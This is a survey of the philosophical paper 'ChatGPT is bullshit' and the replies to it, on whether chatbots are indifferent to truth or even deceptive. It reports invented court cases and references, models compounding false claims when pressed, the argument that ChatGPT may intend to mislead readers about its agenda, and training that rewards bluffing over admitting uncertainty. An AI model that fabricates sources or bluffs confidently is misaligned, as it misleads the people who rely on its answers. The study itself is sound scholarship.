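# "ChatGPT is bullshit": responses and critiques

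## What the paper argued and how widely it was read

"ChatGPT is bullshit" is a philosophy paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow, published in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in June 2024. It concerns large language models (LLMs), such as the one behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and companies usually train them further to answer helpfully. Chatbots built on LLMs sometimes invent facts, quotations and references and present them as confidently as everything else. Most people call these inventions "hallucinations". Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed the word "bullshit" instead, in the technical sense that the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave it, roughly speech from someone who does not care whether it is true. They argued that the word fits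 everything ChatGPT writes, including the parts that are correct.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" drew an unusually large audience for an article in an academic ethics journal. Times Higher Education's *Blind faith in tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics* reported that it had been read more than 400,000 times by 2 July 2024, about a month after publication. It came out during marking season, when lecturers were complaining of AI-written essays, and Hicks told Times Higher Education that he hoped the new terminology might put students off the technology. On 17 July, Hicks and his two co-authors made their case to general readers in *Scientific American*. Mind Matters (2024) quoted that piece under its first title, "ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating'—It's Bullshitting!"; its title online is now *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*.

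Journalists also used the word. *Wired* ran an investigation of the AI search tool Perplexity under the headline "Perplexity Is a Bullshit Machine", a reference to the Glasgow paper, according to Fast Company's *Why experts are using the word bullshit to describe AI's flaws*. *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a critique in Times Higher Education, conceded that the framing "swept academia", and several philosophers have since published replies.

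Others had applied the word "bullshit" to ChatGPT before this paper. In December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT's release, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator* (AI as Normal Technology) that by Frankfurt's definition it was "the greatest bullshitter ever". The management scholar Ethan Mollick also used the word that year. In 2023, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu argued that it was a better term than "hallucinating" in *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (Undark). When the linguistics blog Language Log posted the paper's abstract in June 2024, under the title *ChatGPT is bullshit*, one of the first commenters asked whether this was supposed to be a new insight. Hicks, Humphries and Slater added a worked-out argument. They split Frankfurt's notion into two kinds and tried to show that ChatGPT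 meets the definition of at least one of them, whatever one thinks about machine minds. In *Output first*, the philosopher Jeremy Wyatt lists seven earlier uses of the word for LLMs but still calls this paper "the spark" for the recent debate.

### How ChatGPT produces text

"ChatGPT is bullshit" begins its argument by explaining how LLMs are built and how they generate text. Researchers feed a program a large body of text, mostly from the internet, have it repeatedly guess the next word, and give it positive or negative feedback depending on whether it guessed right. This produces a statistical model that nobody wrote by hand. The model assigns each word a vector, a list of numbers that places the word in an abstract space near other words that occur in similar contexts. When the program writes, it computes another vector for the text so far, uses both kinds of vector to work out how likely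 each word is to come next, and picks one of the more likely words. It repeats this until the response looks complete. A setting called "temperature" controls how often it picks a word other than the most likely one. A higher temperature makes the text seem more creative but also makes it more likely to be false.

Human trainers later judge whether the outputs are sensible, as the authors explain in Scientific American, but on their account no step in the process checks whether a sentence is true.

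"ChatGPT is bullshit" gives examples of false output. In 2023 a lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a brief and discovered that most of the cases it cited did not exist. Two researchers who asked ChatGPT to support its claims about a biological subject got five references from the early 2000s. None of the titles was real, and the identification numbers belonged to unrelated papers. When asked to back up a false claim, a model rarely corrected itself and more often added more false claims.

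Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that connecting the model to a source of facts would not reliably fix this. Training it on a database makes text resembling the database more likely, but does not guarantee that the facts come through intact. If the model consults the database instead, it has to write the query, which it does as it writes everything else, by estimating what is plausible. It can write the wrong query or misread the answer. Their evidence was a 2023 test in which GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, had access to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha and still regularly got problems wrong. Error rates from 2023 are weak evidence about later systems, but the authors concluded that developers built LLMs to produce convincing text, not to represent the world.

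### Frankfurt's account of bullshit

Frankfurt's essay "On Bullshit" first appeared in 1986 and became a bestselling small book in 2005. Its main contrast is between bullshit and lying. Hicks, Humphries and Slater adopt the traditional definition of lying, which is telling another person something one believes to be false with the intention that they believe it. A liar therefore has to keep track of what he takes to be the truth in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter does not. In a passage quoted by the education scholar Punya Mishra, Frankfurt writes that the liar defies the authority of the truth, while the bullshitter "pays no attention to it at all". For this reason he thought bullshit was a greater enemy of truth than lying.

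A bullshitter's claims may happen to be true. A student who has not done the reading but wants to sound knowledgeable may get several things right, and so may a politician who says whatever will please the voters. Both choose their words for their effect and would say the same things even if they were false.

On the account so far, something is bullshit because it lacks a certain relation to the truth. Much of Frankfurt's essay reads this way. He calls "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit, in words that Naked Capitalism (2023) quotes when applying the essay to ChatGPT. But elsewhere he requires something more. The bullshitter need not deceive anyone about the facts or his beliefs about them, but he must try to deceive people about what he is doing. In the passage that Language Log reproduces, Frankfurt says the bullshitter's one essential distinguishing feature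 is that "in a certain way he misrepresents what he is up to". The bullshitter presents himself as trying to tell the truth and hides that he has no central interest in whether his statements are true.

This second condition is positive because it requires an intention. Wyatt states the standard reading as follows: a person bullshits exactly when he asserts something without caring whether it is true, intending to deceive his audience about that indifference.

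The two conditions are not always met together, even in Frankfurt's own examples. In the best known, Fania Pascal, a Cambridge acquaintance of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, was unwell and told him that she felt "like a dog that has just been run over". Frankfurt uses her harmless remark to illustrate a lack of concern with truth, because she neither believes the statement true nor, as a liar would, believes it false and asserts it anyway. That satisfies the negative condition, but it is much harder to see how she satisfies the positive one. Hicks, Humphries and Slater find it barely credible that she was trying to deceive Wittgenstein about how much she knew of the feelings of injured dogs.

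Advertising raises the same difficulty. Frankfurt counted it among the classic paradigms of bullshit and discussed the Marlboro advertisements that presented smokers as brave, like cowboys. But the public expects advertisers to say misleading things, and an advertiser can succeed without anyone believing the message, by attaching a pleasant association to a brand. So it would be odd to say that the people who made those advertisements were pretending to believe them.

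### Soft and hard bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater respond by treating bullshit as a genus with more than one species. They have some licence from Frankfurt, who conceded in a 2002 reply to the philosopher G. A. Cohen that Cohen's quite different notion, a kind of text that nobody could make clear, also deserved the name. Their definitions are these:

- **Bullshit (general):** any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
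- **Hard bullshit:** bullshit that comes with an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda.
- **Soft bullshit:** bullshit that comes without that intention.

Hard bullshit follows Frankfurt's explicit account, including its positive condition. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to the truth, so it covers Pascal's remark and the cigarette advertisements.

Besides giving examples, "ChatGPT is bullshit" defends the wider definition by appealing to harm. Frankfurt thought indifference to truth extremely dangerous because civilised life depends on people respecting the difference between true and false. A speaker who disguises his indifference weakens that respect, but so does one who talks for the sake of talking and has no wish to mislead anybody about it. If that danger is why bullshit is worth identifying, there is little point in a definition that excludes the idle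 talker.

The general category of bullshit is also useful in practice because one can call bullshit knowing only that a speaker does not care about the truth, without knowing what he wants the audience to think of him. This matters a good deal for ChatGPT because people disagree about whether it has intentions. To call it a hard bullshitter, one must first take a view on whether an LLM can be an agent. "ChatGPT is bullshit" uses "agent" to mean something with beliefs and intentions, and sets aside consciousness, autonomy and moral responsibility.

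### The argument by cases

The main argument is designed to work on either view of machine intentions. Laid out premise by premise, it runs:

1. Either ChatGPT has intentions or it does not.
2. If it has none, then it does not intend to convey truths.
3. If it has some, they follow from its design, and its makers designed it to be convincing rather than accurate. So in this case too it does not intend to convey truths.
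4. Something that produces statements without intending to convey truths is indifferent to whether those statements are true.
5. Therefore ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth of what it writes, and what it writes is bullshit.

The first two premises are close to trivial. The third is a claim about how LLMs work, based on the account of next-word prediction above. "ChatGPT is bullshit" hardly states the fourth; it moves from "does not intend to convey truths" to "is indifferent" with a "so". Yet the whole argument depends on this premise, because the definition of bullshit requires indifference.

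Hicks, Humphries and Slater anticipate one doubt about the third premise. A sentence can be a likely continuation because it is true, so if the people who wrote the training text were right more often than chance, a program that imitates them will tend to be too. They accept this but deny that it undermines the premise. Good human bullshit also contains some truth, which helps make it convincing, and nobody concludes that the bullshitter cares about accuracy. Where ChatGPT does track the truth, they write, it does so "indirectly, and incidentally". They therefore hold, in Scientific American, that the program is bullshitting even when what it says is true, because the same process produces both its true and false sentences.

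"ChatGPT is bullshit" concludes that ChatGPT is "at minimum" a soft bullshitter. Under a strict reading of the definitions, soft and hard bullshit exclude each other, since hard bullshit requires an intention to mislead and soft bullshit requires that there be none. "At minimum" is best read as meaning that indifference to truth is already established, and that an intention to mislead, if there is one, would make the charge worse.

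The authors agree that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter, though a rock does not care about the truth either. Books can contain bullshit without being bullshitters. Being unable to care about the truth is therefore not enough to make something a bullshitter, and the authors point to other features of ChatGPT. It produces text itself. It appears to perform speech acts, such as asserting and answering, independently of its users and designers, and most philosophers agree that its sentences are typically meaningful. Its design also makes attempts at bullshit succeed in a way that the design of a pen or a dictionary does not. Some would say that the output has no meaning without an intention to communicate. The authors reply that one can still talk about the sentences as though they expressed claims, as readers do with fiction.

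### The "bullshit machine" and its users

The paper makes two claims that go further. The first is that ChatGPT is a "bullshit machine" and the person using it is the bullshitter, who does not care whether the output is true but wants a reader to believe it. The paper's example is a student who hands in a generated essay. A student who cared about accuracy would not rely on a program notorious for making up sources. But the student does care that the text passes as the work of an interested and attentive writer. A recipe for Bakewell tarts would be of no use to a student who had asked for an essay on the philosophy of science.

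People can produce bullshit with a pen or a word processor, but nobody calls those bullshit machines. "ChatGPT is bullshit" therefore looks for a place for ChatGPT between the tool and the human bullshitter. A pen creates nothing unless a writer directs it, while a human bullshitter acts on his own initiative. ChatGPT needs a prompt but then composes the text itself. The paper compares it with a thesaurus that a student has used to find impressive words. The student's essay may be bullshit, but it would be wrong to call the thesaurus a bullshit artist. ChatGPT does more than the thesaurus because the bullshit originates in it.

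Bergstrom and Ogbunu had already attributed the intent to the machine's creators. They wrote in Undark that algorithms bullshit when their creators design them to impress or persuade without taking care over truth. The student essay attributes the intent to the users instead. Hicks, Humphries and Slater also discuss the creators when they turn to hard bullshit.

### Why ChatGPT may be a hard bullshitter

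The other claim, which the authors call more controversial, is that ChatGPT itself may produce hard bullshit. To do so, it would have to intend to mislead readers about its agenda. The authors do not think it has intentions in precisely the way humans do, but they offer two arguments that it intends to deceive in a robust, "although perhaps not literal", sense.

One argument is that ChatGPT's primary function, imitating human speech, may amount to an intention. ChatGPT acquired this function in training, which resembles the selective breeding of animals in that it kept what imitated well and discarded the rest. Such selection gives things a purpose, as a heart has the purpose of pumping blood, and many naturalistic philosophers of mind explain the aims of human and animal minds in terms of such functions. If ChatGPT's function does amount to an intention, then ChatGPT intends to come across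 as a normal conversational partner with beliefs and an agenda of its own, which in many cases it is not. This would be deception about what it is doing, which Frankfurt's positive condition requires, whether or not any particular sentence is false.

The second argument uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires because doing so helps to predict and explain its behaviour. The stance is most useful when one does not know how a system works inside, as with ChatGPT, whose makers built it to chat but left the details of how it does so to machine learning. Someone who assumes that ChatGPT wants to tell the truth will often predict its behaviour wrongly. Someone who thinks it has misperceived something will expect better inputs to fix the problem, but the paper reports that this had worked poorly if at all.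 Someone who assumes that it wants to pass for a person, and makes things up because they sound about right, will better predict where it goes wrong. Dennett's test therefore supports ascribing the intentions of a hard bullshitter to ChatGPT.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" acknowledges that both routes depend on disputed views about mind and meaning, and it offers a fallback. It argues that, whether or not the program has intentions, someone involved is trying to deceive the reader about the nature of the enterprise, and that this is enough to call the *output* hard bullshit. The paper claims certainty only for the argument by cases, and it holds that the practical upshot is much the same either way: nobody should rely on what the chatbot writes.

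"ChatGPT is bullshit" objects to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a perceiver whose senses have failed on a particular occasion, whereas an LLM perceives nothing and produces false sentences the same way it produces true ones. The paper adds that the word makes the machine sound human, which can draw blame away from the people who build and use it, and that the word encourages engineers to look for the fault in the program's inputs.

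## Can something without a mind be indifferent to truth?

In one branch of the argument by cases, ChatGPT has no intentions. If so, it does not intend to convey truths, which makes it indifferent to truth and therefore a soft bullshitter. Hicks, Humphries and Slater recognized that a rock has no intentions either, so the same reasoning would seem to apply to it. They answered that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text and seems to perform speech acts, and that its makers designed it to convince.

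Producing text matters because the definition of bullshit in "ChatGPT is bullshit" requires an utterance and a speaker, and a rock provides neither. If producing text is enough to make something a speaker, the paper is only applying its definition here. The definition doesn't mention design, but the argument seems to need it. A program that reads the instruments at a weather station might write "It is 12 degrees and raining in Glasgow". It composes its own sentences and appears to be telling people something. But it has no intentions, so it doesn't intend to convey truths. By the reasoning above, it bullshits every time it reports the weather. Hardly anyone would accept that, and the obvious reason is that engineers built the program to get the weather right.

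The argument, then, distinguishes ChatGPT from the weather program by a claim about what its makers built it to do. It already uses that claim on its other branch, for readers who think ChatGPT does have intentions. The lack of a mind adds very little to the argument on either branch, although the first branch was supposed to be trivial.

The definition also needs a smaller correction. Wyatt points out that someone who asks a question is indifferent to its truth, since questions are neither true nor false, but that doesn't make the question bullshit. "ChatGPT is bullshit" presumably uses "utterance" to mean something like an assertion. That is sensible, but it means a chatbot can bullshit only if it can assert things.

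Hicks, Humphries and Slater do not appear to have answered these critics in print, although Slater and Humphries returned to the rival term "hallucination" in a two-page article, *Another reason to call bullshit on AI "hallucinations"* (2025). The best available replies come from the original paper and from philosophers working on related questions.

### Is indifference an attitude?

Someone who is indifferent to football has usually come across it and doesn't care about it. If indifference is always a state of mind like this, something without a mind cannot be indifferent to truth. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, objects on these grounds that the charge misapplies Frankfurt's concept to something that is not an agent. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* likewise objects that the word "bullshit" presumes agency and a "motivational indifference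 to truth" in systems that generate sequences of signs.

But "indifferent" also has a weaker sense in English. People call the universe indifferent to human suffering without supposing that it has thought about it. Frankfurt often used the word this way. Dropping his requirement of deception is not unusual. *Epistemically exploitative bullshit* observes that the philosophers Andreas Stokke and Don Fallis disregard it, "like many others".

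Those philosophers were still writing about people, however. In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, the philosopher Sarah Fisher (2024) surveys the rival definitions, which include speaking without adequate evidence and speaking with too little concern for the audience, and notes that they all assume bullshitters have mental states. Frankfurt's explanation of the indifference does too. In a passage quoted in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, he writes that bullshitters want to manipulate their listeners' opinions, care primarily about whether their words achieve this, and are "correspondingly" more or less indifferent to truth. They are indifferent because they have other priorities, unlike the universe, which has none.

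Hicks, Humphries and Slater come close to conceding the point. They say that Quassim Cassam's "epistemic insouciance", a vicious attitude towards truth, is closer to hard bullshit than to soft, because it requires something in the speaker. The thin sense of "indifferent" is legitimate English, and Fisher grants it for the sake of argument. But only part of what Frankfurt wrote supports it, and without a further condition about design, it also counts the weather program as a bullshitter.

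### Does a chatbot say anything?

Fisher's main objection is that LLMs may not say anything, and a bullshitter has to say something to be indifferent to its truth. On the standard view, for which she cites the philosopher Paul Grice, a speaker says something only if he has the right kind of intentions. Wind in the trees can sound like a person saying "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi", but neither has said anything. If LLMs lack intentions, they have not said anything either, and calling them bullshitters would be a category error because they are not speakers.

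The natural reply is that a chatbot's sentences, unlike the stones' "hi", mean something. Philosophers disagree about this. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that any expression has many possible interpretations, and that a speaker's intentions and other attitudes are needed to settle which is correct. It concludes that LLM outputs, however useful, have no meaning because LLMs have no such attitudes.

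Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that meaning is "a low bar". On their view, a proper theory of human language already covers chatbot text without crediting the program with mental states. Even people sometimes produce words that differ from what they had in mind. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from two older theories. Gareth Evans held that the meaning of a name depends partly on a community's practice of using it, and Ruth Millikan explained the meaning of a linguistic item by its history of reproduction. ChatGPT's "Paris" has such a history, because the program picked up the word from text by people who used it to name the city, whereas the stones' "hi" does not. Communicative intentions may be only one source of meaning, and LLM text may get its meaning from another.

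This second group has the better case, since it explains why chatbot sentences are so informative. But a phrasebook is also full of meaningful sentences, and it isn't a speaker. Fisher accepts that chatbot sentences have conventional meanings, and she even allows a loose sense in which a model "says" whatever its sentence conventionally means. She objects that Hicks, Humphries and Slater are talking about the activity of bullshitting, which needs a speaker, and meaningful text does not provide one. Their fallback is that readers can treat the sentences as though they expressed claims, but that too gives the sentences content without making the program a speaker.

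*Chatbot apologies* (2025) holds that calling chatbot output bullshit "dovetails with" recognising that chatbots cannot make genuine assertions. But if Wyatt is right that bullshit in the Glasgow sense has to be asserted, the two claims conflict.

### Mindless bullshitting

Fisher still thinks the comparison with human bullshitters is broadly right, so she adapts the notion to things without minds. She defines "mindless bullshitting" as issuing "propositional content in response to fact-seeking prompts" without having assessed whether it is true or false.

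A model can "issue" content without being a speaker. A fact-seeking prompt, such as a question about the capital of France rather than a request for a fairy tale, supplies the setting in which a sentence counts as information. Fisher explains "assessed" in terms of procedure, though the word suggests a mind. She asks whether information that could confirm or refute the content constrains the model's output. In her view, the presence or absence of this check mirrors the presence or absence of a human speaker's attitude to truth.

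Fisher therefore keeps a counterpart of Frankfurt's indifference to truth. She sets aside the bullshitter's indifference to what his audience believes, which is also part of Frankfurt's account, because something with no attitudes towards its users may meet that condition automatically. She also drops the requirement that a bullshitter intend to deceive people about what he is doing, as "ChatGPT is bullshit" does in its account of soft bullshit. Frankfurt thought that bullshitting and lying exclude each other, and Fisher mostly leaves open whether that holds for LLMs.

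Fisher's definition sensibly excludes the awkward examples. Wind and rocks do not bullshit because they answer no questions, and the weather program does not because it uses its instruments to answer. A chatbot that writes a fairy tale on request does not bullshit either, whereas Hicks, Humphries and Slater apply the word to everything it writes. But on Fisher's account, lacking a mind or intentions is not enough to make a chatbot a bullshitter. That depends on whether anything in the system checks its answers, and she thinks developers could add such checks.

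Fisher leaves open how her notion of bullshit relates to human bullshitting. They may be two types of one behaviour, or "bullshitting" may be a metaphor when applied to machines. Her definition might even cover people. She expects the answer to depend on which view explains more. There is reason to group the two together if the danger of bullshit lies entirely in content that people or machines produce without regard for truth, but not if it lies in the character of the bullshitter.

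Wyatt also offers a definition that doesn't require a mind. He says an entity is bullshitting when it runs a process that produces bullshit more often than not. Under this definition, whether a chatbot is bullshitting depends on how often its output is bullshit.

### Could a chatbot care?

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) object to the analogy between LLMs and human bullshitters. As Wyatt reports their argument, a human soft bullshitter does not care whether certain of his claims are true but is capable of caring, and it is highly contentious whether an LLM is capable of that. A columnist makes a similar point in KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* about a used-car salesman who promises that the brake linings are new with no idea whether they are. The columnist writes that the salesman, unlike an LLM, can tell the difference between speaking the truth and bullshitting.

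Aristotle observed that a thing is blind only if it lacks sight it would naturally have, which is why nobody calls a stone blind. If indifference to truth works the same way, only something that could have cared about truth can be indifferent to it, and calling a chatbot indifferent treats it as a kind of person. "Bullshit" would then have the same fault that Hicks, Humphries and Slater find in "hallucination", which they complain makes the machine sound human. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* lists both terms among the metaphors that often import assumptions about minds. In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) found that none of the mental metaphors they examined gave a better understanding of chatbots' factual errors.

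"ChatGPT is bullshit" has an answer to this objection. Its definition of soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth, which a program can have without having a mind. The same authors wrote in Scientific American that ChatGPT and its peers "cannot care", so their case already includes the incapacity that Gunkel and Coghlan point to. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it works less well for the paper's comparisons with the bluffing student and the vote-seeking politician, who both ought to know better. "Bullshitter" is a term of reproach, and a thing that cannot care does not deserve reproach. The paper explicitly sets moral responsibility aside, but it is hard to hear the word without inferring blame.

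Wyatt does not consider the objection decisive. He allows that it may become desirable to anthropomorphise LLMs to a significant degree as they and our understanding of them advance. That would weaken Gunkel and Coghlan's complaint, but it would also weaken the assumption this branch of the argument starts from, that chatbots have no intentions.

### Motive and harm

Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, argues that bullshit requires a motive as well as indifference to truth. In Times Higher Education, summarising his 2025 reply in *Ethics and Information Technology*, he says that Frankfurt's project was moral, and that bullshit threatens respect for truth because the bullshitter pursues an ulterior aim regardless of what is true. Without that aim, "the concept collapses". Someone rehearsing a play or singing a lyric is indifferent to whether the words are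 true but is hardly bullshitting. Routledge holds that chatbots have no truth-threatening motives either. They have biases, some of which come from their owners' politics, but bias need not involve indifference to truth.

The actor is a counterexample to the Glasgow definition as worded, because he produces utterances without caring whether they are true. Restricting the definition to assertions would exclude him, since he asserts nothing and everybody knows it. But appealing to what everybody knows raises a problem, because the public also expects cigarette advertisements to mislead, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater count those as bullshit. Routledge can distinguish the two cases by motive, since the advertiser is trying to sell cigarettes and the actor is trying to learn his lines. He has more trouble explaining the case of Fania Pascal, who had no ulterior motive when she compared herself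 to a run-over dog.

Frankfurt's text gives Routledge some further support. Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from the talk in a "bull session", where people try out opinions and everyone understands that they may not mean them. Such talk is openly unconcerned with truth, so it should count as soft bullshit by the Glasgow definition. "ChatGPT is bullshit" mentions this exemption in a footnote but does not explain how it fits the paper's view.

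Their stronger reply is about harm. Frankfurt partly blamed declining respect for truth on the "mindlessly frivolous attitude" of people who accept bullshit as harmless. That attitude belongs to the audience, so it could spread just as well if the text came from a machine with no aims. Polluted water, similarly, makes people ill even if nobody poisoned it. Routledge is therefore wrong that nothing of moral importance remains without a motive, although any blame would fall on the people who make and use the program. The harm argument does not show that machine text is the same *kind* of thing as human bullshit, because different things can do the same damage. Nor does "ChatGPT is bullshit" offer evidence that reading chatbot text weakens anyone's respect for truth.

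### Does hard bullshit avoid these objections?

If ChatGPT intends to pass for someone with beliefs, most of these objections no longer apply. It would have states of mind, so its indifference could be an attitude. It might also qualify as a speaker, and it would have something like the ulterior motive that Routledge asks for.

It is hard to show that ChatGPT intends to mislead. One of the paper's two arguments relies on function. Training selected for human-sounding text, as evolution selects for useful organs. But selection can produce a function of misleading without any intention to mislead. Some orchids have flowers that resemble female bees, and males that try to mate with them carry off the pollen. The resemblance deceives the bees, but nobody thinks that the orchid intends to deceive them or that it is bullshitting. "ChatGPT is bullshit" says that ChatGPT intends to deceive in a sense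 that is "perhaps not literal". That would seem to make ChatGPT a bullshitter only in a non-literal sense, which many of the critics could accept.

The other argument in "ChatGPT is bullshit" relies on Dennett's intentional stance, which attributes to a program whichever intentions best predict its behaviour. Those intentions would therefore change if the behaviour did, and a chatbot whose answers were reliably correct would count as wanting to get things right.

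Both arguments are also fully open to the charge of attributing agency to chatbots, a form of anthropomorphism that an article in Scientific American warns readers against. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which proposes a way to measure LLMs' indifference to truth, openly treats AI systems as agents capable of bullshit "in Frankfurt's full sense". It rejects a definition by Bergstrom, who locates the intent in the designers because he thinks AI lacks beliefs in any meaningful sense. Treating AI systems as agents is a choice of framework and does not establish that they have intentions.

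As a last resort, "ChatGPT is bullshit" attributes the intention to someone other than ChatGPT. Frankfurt held that bullshit remains bullshit when another person repeats it, as long as it came from "someone who was unconcerned" with its truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater use this to link the student's essay to the program. But in their example the student is repeating what ChatGPT produced, so Frankfurt's rule applies only if ChatGPT is already a "someone" who can be unconcerned. If the student is the bullshitter instead, it no longer matters whether ChatGPT has a mind, but the charge then depends on whether the student hands in ChatGPT's paragraph unread or checks every claim in it first.

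## Is everything a chatbot writes produced without regard to truth?

The other branch of the argument by cases supposes that ChatGPT does have intentions. "ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that because its makers designed the chatbot to be convincing rather than accurate, it has no intention of telling the truth and bullshits even when it is right. This argument depends on how companies build chatbots, and they build them rather differently now than in June 2024.

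The claim still has defenders. The Bachelor's *Humility and hallucinations* (2026), an opinion piece from Wabash College, holds that all LLM output is bullshit "even if most of it is in fact true". It considers the objection that the companies, at least, must care about truth, since unreliable models would not support such a huge industry. It grants that the objection is a good one but looks for an error in it by examining how companies train the models. That is a sensible approach, though the answer depends on the kind of training.

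### Finding north without knowing about it

In Times Higher Education, Routledge argues that an LLM can track truth indirectly, just as a compass needle helps people find geographic north though it responds only to the Earth's magnetic field. For example, after the words "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and", the most probable next word also makes the sentence true. How well this works depends on the training text and on later adjustments to the model, but Routledge thinks it is misleading to call such a program indifferent to truth.

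One test of whether chatbots track the truth is whether their output would have been different if the facts had been. If France had moved its capital to Lyon in 1950, the training text would be full of references to Lyon as the capital, and chatbots would give that answer. Fisher describes the truths that unconstrained models produce as apparently "mere accidental by-products". That seems too strong for well-known facts like this one, but it is fair for obscure ones. The court cases that ChatGPT invented for the lawyer's brief would probably have read much the same whatever the courts had decided. A reader commenting on Routledge's article objected that a compass points to the magnetic pole rather than the geographic one, and becomes erratic near the geographic pole. That makes the compass a better comparison, since an LLM is also reliable on some subjects and not on others.

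The connection also depends on what people write. They write truths, but they also write advertisements, horoscopes and padded CVs. A program that imitates those will produce more of them, so part of the problem starts with human writing.

People also rely on indirect connections to the truth. In *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024), the philosopher Florian Cova imagines a man who trusts television documentaries and repeats their claims without checking them. He hears in one that homeopathy can cure cancer and in another that it does not work. He takes equal care in both cases, but only the first claim sounds like bullshit when he repeats it. Cova thinks most people share most claims this way, so if the definition of bullshit included this habit, most human speech would be bullshit.

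Hicks, Humphries and Slater can accept all this, because they already concede that ChatGPT tracks truth "indirectly, and incidentally". Indirectness is a weak objection if people's knowledge is often indirect too. The stronger objection is that the tracking is incidental. A compass points north because its makers chose a needle that would, whereas Hicks, Humphries and Slater hold that an LLM gets things right only because true sentences tend to be plausible.

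### Checking and looking things up

Fisher argues that developers can add a check for truth to a chatbot. By her definition of mindless bullshitting, a chatbot stops bullshitting once it assesses its factual answers for truth. She illustrates this with two ChatGPT conversations. In October 2023, she asked it to describe the time when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond, though she knew of no such incident. ChatGPT said it happened at a country event in the summer of 1992 and that Major emerged soaked but smiling. In November, she entered the same prompt, and ChatGPT replied that no such incident was on record.

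Fisher suggested that ChatGPT might have begun checking its answers between the two it gave her, but she withdrew the suggestion in a footnote because other users had still obtained false stories from the same or similar prompts. Two answers could not have shown much anyway, because ChatGPT picks its words partly at random. Her argument requires only that such checks be possible, and she describes several. A system could compare a draft with online sources before showing it to the user, and delete or flag whatever does not match. It could recognise a factual question and pass it to a search engine or to Wolfram Alpha. Or it could use "retrieval-augmented generation", fetching information from an outside source and giving the user that instead of freely generated text.

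Fisher does not require the answer to be true or the source to be good. People who sincerely repeat poor evidence are mistaken, not bullshitting. She thinks a system that checked its statements and released only the false ones would be doing something closer to lying.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" rejects connecting models to databases as a remedy, on the ground that models use a database only "to make their responses more convincing". A model can garble a source it has correctly found. But when a chatbot gets the distance between two cities from Wolfram Alpha and copies it out, the number depends on where the cities are, even if it also makes the answer more convincing.

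Fisher's standard is low, however. A chatbot that compared every answer with one very unreliable website would meet it, so learning that a chatbot had stopped "bullshitting" in Fisher's sense would not alone give users much reason to believe its answers.

### Training for correct answers

Wyatt reports a related objection from Gunkel and Coghlan, who point out that LLMs fine-tuned (trained further) for correctness appear to track truth. They conclude that it is misleading to call these models wholly indifferent to truth.

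Hicks, Humphries and Slater briefly discussed one such method in 2024, OpenAI's plan to train models in step-by-step reasoning. They doubted that it would completely solve the problem and were unsure whether the result would still be a large language model "rather than some broader form of AI". They could defend their argument by saying that today's chatbots are a broader form of AI, but then the argument would no longer apply to those chatbots.

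AI companies have since trained models on large numbers of mathematical and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The model receives a reward for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, however plausible. If training gives a program its function, as "ChatGPT is bullshit" holds, then this training should give a model the function of getting answers right, at least for problems of that kind.

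Cova has a good example, though about people, against the possible objection that the model's output is aimed only at reward. A scientist wants a Nobel Prize more than the truth, but he knows his theories must be true to win it, so he scrutinises his evidence and corrects his mistakes. It would be very odd to call his theories bullshit.

Mathematics is a hard case for the argument in "ChatGPT is bullshit". Suppose an LLM writes a proof of a difficult conjecture, and the proof passes Lean, a program that checks every step. If everything an LLM writes is bullshit, this proof is bullshit too. But the argument relies on a contrast between convincing and accurate text, and whether a proof passes Lean doesn't depend on how convincing it sounds.

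Lean can only accept or reject the proofs it receives, so the model had to find this one. A program whose output bore no relation to mathematical truth would almost never have found it. This counts against the possible defence that the regard for truth belongs to Lean and not to the model.

No program can check an everyday fact, such as the address of a polling place, the way Lean checks a proof. A chatbot may look the address up and find an outdated one, which Fisher would not count as bullshit, or it may guess.

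Rewarding correct answers can even encourage bluffing. Wyatt quotes OpenAI researchers, who explained in 2025 that standard training and testing "reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". A model that gets no credit for answering "I don't know" scores better by guessing, as a student does in a multiple-choice exam with no penalty for wrong answers. So the 2024 claim that tools and further training only make text more convincing is out of date where something reliable checks the result, but it remains a reasonable worry elsewhere.

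### Measuring indifference

If regard for truth varies with training, it should be possible to measure the variation. *Machine Bullshit*, by Kaiqu Liang of Princeton and colleagues, tries to do so with a "Bullshit Index". For each of a set of statements, the researchers record the model's "internal belief" *p*, a probability between 0 and 1 that the statement is true, and its explicit claim *y*, which is 1 if it says the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. The index is

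BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|

where *r* is the correlation between beliefs and claims. The formula ignores the sign of the correlation because a liar's claims depend on his beliefs as closely as an honest person's do, only in reverse.

Suppose three models all assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 to four statements but make different claims about them:

| Model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Correlation | Bullshit Index |
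|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | true | true | false | false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Lying | false | false | true | true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Indifferent | true | false | false | true | 0 | 1 |

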